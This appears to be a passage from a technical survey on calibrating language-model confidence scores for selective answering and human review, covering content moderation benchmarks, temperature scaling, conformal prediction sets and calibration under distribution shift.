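If a wrong action costs as much as ten reviews, the system should act only on answers with more than a 90% chance of being right. With a calibrated score, the operator can simply set the threshold at 90%. The number of answers that pass depends partly on discrimination, which is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

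### Content moderation with human review

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six open general-purpose language models as content moderators on about 200 items from each of seven public safety benchmarks, half harmful and half benign. For each item, the model chose "flag" or "do not flag" and stated a confidence from 1 to 10. Hu also recorded the token probability of the chosen option, fitted one temperature per model on half of the items, and measured the ECE on the other half. The temperatures and ECEs below are averages over 20 random splits. The last column gives the error rate that remains if people review the half of the items with the lowest token probability.

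| Model | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Error rate, all items | Error rate, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
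| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

All six models were overconfident, and scaling with a single temperature reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. With only two options, scaling can't change the order of the items by confidence, so the same items go to reviewers before and after it.

Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B had the same ECE before scaling and similar values after it. But suppose each moderates 1,000 items and people review the 500 with the lowest confidence. Qwen leaves 22 errors among the other 500 and OLMo leaves about 124. Reviewing a random 500 would have left 68 and 161. Qwen's confidence therefore removes about two-thirds of the errors that would remain after random review, and OLMo's removes less than a quarter. (Hu treats the Qwen2.5-32B results as indicative, because some of them come from a compressed version of the model.)

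Temperature scaling also left the decisions unchanged. Llama flagged 85% of the benign items and 92% of the harmful ones. Adding an offset to its flag score might have corrected some of these false alarms, just as moving the threshold helped in the logic test by Villuri and colleagues, but Hu fitted only temperatures.

In Hu's comparison, token probability was the best signal for choosing items to review in all six models. It had the lowest area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage. For Gemma, the AURC was 0.082 for token probability, 0.097 for stated confidence and 0.163 for agreement among five samples. Agreement may have done poorly because five samples of a yes-or-no decision can produce only a few levels of agreement.

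Stated confidence had a lower raw ECE than token probability in every model but was worse for choosing items to review. After Hu fitted a temperature, token probability also had the lower ECE in five of the six models.

Stated confidence may be more useful in stronger models. In *Does System One Transfer?*, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) asked models for the sentiment of sentences in English, Indonesian and ten Indonesian regional languages. For frontier Claude and GPT models, stated confidence had an AURC between 0.021 and 0.033. An uninformative score would have an AURC of roughly 0.10 or more, about equal to these models' error rate.

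Hu also tested four models built specifically for moderation. On average, they had fewer false alarms and a lower ECE than the general-purpose models, but not all of them were better at separating errors from correct answers by confidence. ShieldGemma 9B had an ECE of 0.178, against an average of 0.205 for the general-purpose models, but its AURC was worse (0.174 against 0.140) and it missed half of the harmful items.

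### Recalibrating a strong signal

In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) audited typed decision models, which take a text, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option without writing an answer. Brom tested Jev, a commercial service, and Laya, a family of small open models, on 2,000 requests to a virtual assistant in Portuguese and English, with five possible meanings for each request. Brom used half of the requests to fit temperatures and thresholds, and the other half to test them.

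The AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.96, far above most values for stated confidence in small language models. The table shows four of the ten results. The last column gives the highest ECE in any one scenario (for example, requests about dates and times).

| Model and language | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE, raw | ECE after scaling | Worst scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 94.7% | 0.905 | 0.020 | – | 0.077 |
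| Laya multilingual, Portuguese | 73.1% | 0.825 | 0.110 | 0.045 | 0.312 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 97.3% | 0.928 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.083 |
| Laya typed-decisions, English | 90.1% | 0.884 | 0.232 | 0.022 | 0.180 |

Temperature scaling removed nine-tenths of the calibration error of the last model, which had been underconfident. (Brom didn't rescale Jev, because it rounds most of its top probabilities to exactly 1.00 and no temperature can change those.)

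At a confidence of 0.97 or more, error rates were below 1%: Jev made 6 errors in 819 answers in Portuguese and 5 in 862 in English, and the fine-tuned Laya made 8 in 896. In Portuguese, 47 of Jev's 53 errors were among the 181 answers with lower confidence. An operator could let Jev handle more than four-fifths of the Portuguese requests and have people check the rest, where about one answer in four would be wrong. But confidence alone can't identify the six errors among the answers that people wouldn't check.

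After scaling, the multilingual Laya still had an ECE of 0.312 on Portuguese requests about dates and times, compared with 0.045 overall. Small groups inflate the ECE, but Brom doesn't think this explains the whole difference. Separate calibration maps for each scenario might help, as they did for the subgroups Chen and colleagues studied.

Brom then measured the cost of using the threshold formula, counting each review as 1. When an error costs 10, the threshold is 0.9. With the multilingual Laya's raw scores in Portuguese, the cost per request was 0.99, barely below the cost of 1 for having people review everything. Temperature scaling lowered it to 0.79. When an error costs 100, scaling lowered the cost from 3.04 to 1.28, so full review would still have cost less. The fine-tuned version, which was more accurate and had the better signal, cost 0.59.

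Recalibration matters much less if the operator chooses the threshold from labelled answers. In one test with the fine-tuned Laya and a 99% accuracy target, the system on its own handled 883 of 1,000 requests with temperature scaling and 882 without it. The threshold rule used only the order of the scores, which scaling hardly changed.

The choice of rule matters more. The simplest rule is to take the lowest threshold at which the labelled answers reach the target accuracy. In 147 of 190 evaluations, it missed the target in clearly more than 5% of repeated samples. Learn then Test, which requires a statistical bound much as Shen's certificates do, didn't fail this way in any of them. How many requests it excludes depends on the model. For a 99% target, it let the fine-tuned Laya handle 851 of 1,000 Portuguese requests, but let the English Laya (88.7% accuracy, AUROC 0.869) handle only 56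 of 1,000 English ones.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee without calibrated probabilities. It returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For multiple-choice questions, the usual version has four steps:

1. Choose a score that is higher when an option fits the question worse, such as one minus the model's probability for that option.
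2. Compute the score of the right option on each of n held-out labelled questions.
3. Sort these n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold τ, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and α is the share of misses the operator will accept. With 99 questions and α = 0.1, τ is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new question, return every option whose score is at most τ.

*Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (2025) contains the standard proof. If the new question comes from the same distribution as the n held-out questions, the score of its correct option is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks when all the scores are sorted together. The chance that it is among the k lowest is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

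This proof holds for a score of any quality, but *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) notes that the size of the sets depends on how good the score is. With random scores, each of six options would pass a 90% threshold about 90% of the time, so the average set would contain about 5.4 options. Recalibrating the scores with an increasing function can't make the sets smaller, because τ changes with the scores and the same options pass. Temperature scaling over three or more options can change the sets, because it can reorder scores from different questions.

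Brom applied conformal prediction to LIAR2, a dataset in which the task is to guess which of six ratings a fact-checker gave a political claim, from the claim alone. The fine-tuned Laya chose the right rating only 32% of the time. With a 90% coverage target, the prediction sets contained the right rating for 89% to 91% of the claims, but they held 3.9 to 4.6 of the six ratings on average. None of the threshold rules Brom tested met a 90% accuracy target for single answers, so a system using them would have abstained on every claim. The fine-tuned Laya's ECE was below 0.05 after temperature scaling, so its calibration wasn't the main problem.

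A better score can make the same kind of guarantee far more useful by shrinking the prediction sets. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a naive method for predicting a model's next token produced sets averaging 847 tokens. Masking part of the vocabulary and adjusting the temperature reduced the average to 4.3, with 89.7% coverage.

Open-ended questions have no fixed list of options, so the system has to build its sets from sampled answers. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) explains that, as a result, no threshold can give 90% coverage if a right answer appears among the samples for only 80% of the held-out questions.

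*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) targets the error rate among the answers that a system acts on, which also differs from coverage. Suppose 800 of 1,000 questions receive large sets of answers, and 768 of those sets contain the right answer. The other 200 questions receive a single answer each, and 132 of those answers are right. Coverage is 90%, as promised, but a system that acts only on the single answers is wrong 34% of the time.

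### When the questions change

Conformal guarantees and fitted calibration maps both assume that new questions resemble the labelled ones. To see why a map can fail while the ranking holds, let π be the share of answers that are right, and let f₁(s) and f₀(s) be how often right and wrong answers receive the score s. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with score s is right are

π/(1 − π) · f₁(s)/f₀(s).

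AUROC depends only on f₁ and f₀, so it doesn't change if accuracy falls from 80% to 50% while f₁ and f₀ stay the same. But the odds of a correct answer at every score fall to a quarter of their former value, so a score that used to mean a 95% chance of being correct now means 83%. A new offset would correct this, but fitting it requires knowing the new accuracy.

Hu's benchmark shows how large the effect could be in moderation. OLMo flagged 46% of the harmful items and 10% of the benign ones. Because the benchmark had equal numbers of each, 82% of OLMo's flags were right. If only 5% of the posts on a real platform were harmful and both rates stayed the same, just 20% of OLMo's flags would be right, while the share of its "do not flag" decisions that were right would rise from 63% to 97%. A calibration map fitted on the benchmark would therefore assign far too much confidence to flags and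 too little to the other decisions.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) takes calibration maps fitted on one kind of task and applies them to another, across eight kinds. Thirteen models acted as judges and stated the probability that another model's answer was right. The full study covers 1,176 combinations of judge, original task and new task. Platt maps fitted on the original task had a harm rate of 34%, compared with 9% for temperatures fitted to 16 labelled answers from the new task. The comparison changes the type of map as well as the source of the labels, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of local labels. Each test had only 24 questions, and all but one of the judges were small open models.

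Afrin and Shihab also prove that a change in accuracy isn't enough to determine whether a calibration map still works. Suppose half of the answers score 0.25 and half score 0.75. If the scores are calibrated, overall accuracy is 50%. If the two groups swap their accuracies, overall accuracy is still 50%, but every score is now wrong by 0.5. Without labels from the new task or further assumptions, no method can rule out such a swap.

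A map may still be partly useful after a milder change. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports that putting the input text in capitals lowered a model's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its ECE from 0.170 to 0.260. A map fitted on the normal text reduced the ECE to 0.169, and one fitted on the capitalised text reduced it to 0.116, so the old map achieved 63% of the improvement from refitting. For a fine-tuned model, the figure was only 38%. An old map can also do harm. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one calibrator that worked well on familiar data did worse than raw token probabilities on other mathematics problems.

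In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) measured calibration and discrimination separately on unfamiliar data. They studied three guardrails (models that screen text for harmful content or attacks) and trained other models to predict whether a guardrail's decision was right. Each time, they held out one of 13 datasets from training and tested on it. The table shows the raw scores of their best predictor, based on the language model Phi-4, and their weakest.

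| Guardrail | Predictor | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS Safeguard 20B | Phi-4 | 0.206 | 0.781 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | Phi-4 | 0.230 | 0.766 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Phi-4 | 0.216 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.298 | 0.554 |

The Phi-4 scores were useful for ranking decisions but off by more than 20 percentage points on average. These results cover only unfamiliar data, so they don't show how much of the calibration error the shift caused. With the best ranking for each guardrail, a system could have accepted 24% to 36% of decisions with an error rate of at most 10%. Faulkner and colleagues used the labelled test data to find these operating points, so an operator without labels couldn't find the right threshold this way.

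Calibration can also stay the same or improve while selective performance gets worse. Fadli and colleagues found that Jev's ECE was lower on regional languages than on Indonesian in two of three datasets and didn't change clearly in the third, but its AURC was 0.039 to 0.090 higher on the regional languages. They conclude that Jev ranks its errors less well in these languages. However, AURC also rises when a model makes more errors, so the evidence for worse ranking is indirect.

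Brom found a related problem across 51 language versions of the assistant requests. Jev's ECE stayed between 0.009 and 0.030, but a threshold chosen in English to give 95% accuracy reached that target in only eight of them. In English, the threshold had accepted more than 99% of the requests, with 96.2% accuracy. In a harder language, more of the accepted answers have lower confidence. Even if each score still matches the actual accuracy at that score, this lowers the average accuracy above the threshold, and a drop of just over one percentage point was enough to miss the target. Well-calibrated scores would let an operator estimate this drop from the average confidence, without labels, but an ECE of up to three percentage points is too large when the margin is only about one point.

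Jev's good calibration didn't carry over to other tasks. Its ECE rose from 0.020 on the Portuguese requests to 0.076 on news headlines and 0.171 on tweets about finance.

### Evidence from deployed systems

Hu, Brom, Faulkner and colleagues, and Fadli and colleagues all used public datasets, so none of their results measures calibration or discrimination in a deployed system. Fadli and colleagues list a test on real traffic as future work. Faulkner and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, explain that privacy policies and contracts can prevent people from reading what users send to a deployed system. When that happens, nobody can mark the system's decisions as right or wrong, which is necessary to fit a new calibration map or compute an AUROC.

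Even where people are allowed to read the inputs, reviewers normally see only the answers with low confidence, so their labels misrepresent the answers that the system released without review. Brom addressed this in a simulation by also labelling a random 5% of the released answers. Each simulated stream contained 9,000 requests, and partway through, either new topics appeared or some labels swapped meanings. The table shows how often accuracy among released answers fell below 95% after the change, measured over windows of 500 requests.

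| Response to the change | New topics | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% |
| Retrain the model every 3,000 requests | 83% | 62% |
| Refit the calibration map | 57% | 38% |
| Choose a new threshold in every window with Learn then Test | 37% | 21% |

Choosing new thresholds worked best, followed by refitting the calibration map and then retraining the model. Neither new thresholds nor refitting made the model's answers more accurate. The new thresholds also sent many more requests to people, who had to label 302 of every 1,000 when new topics appeared and 572 when labels swapped meanings.
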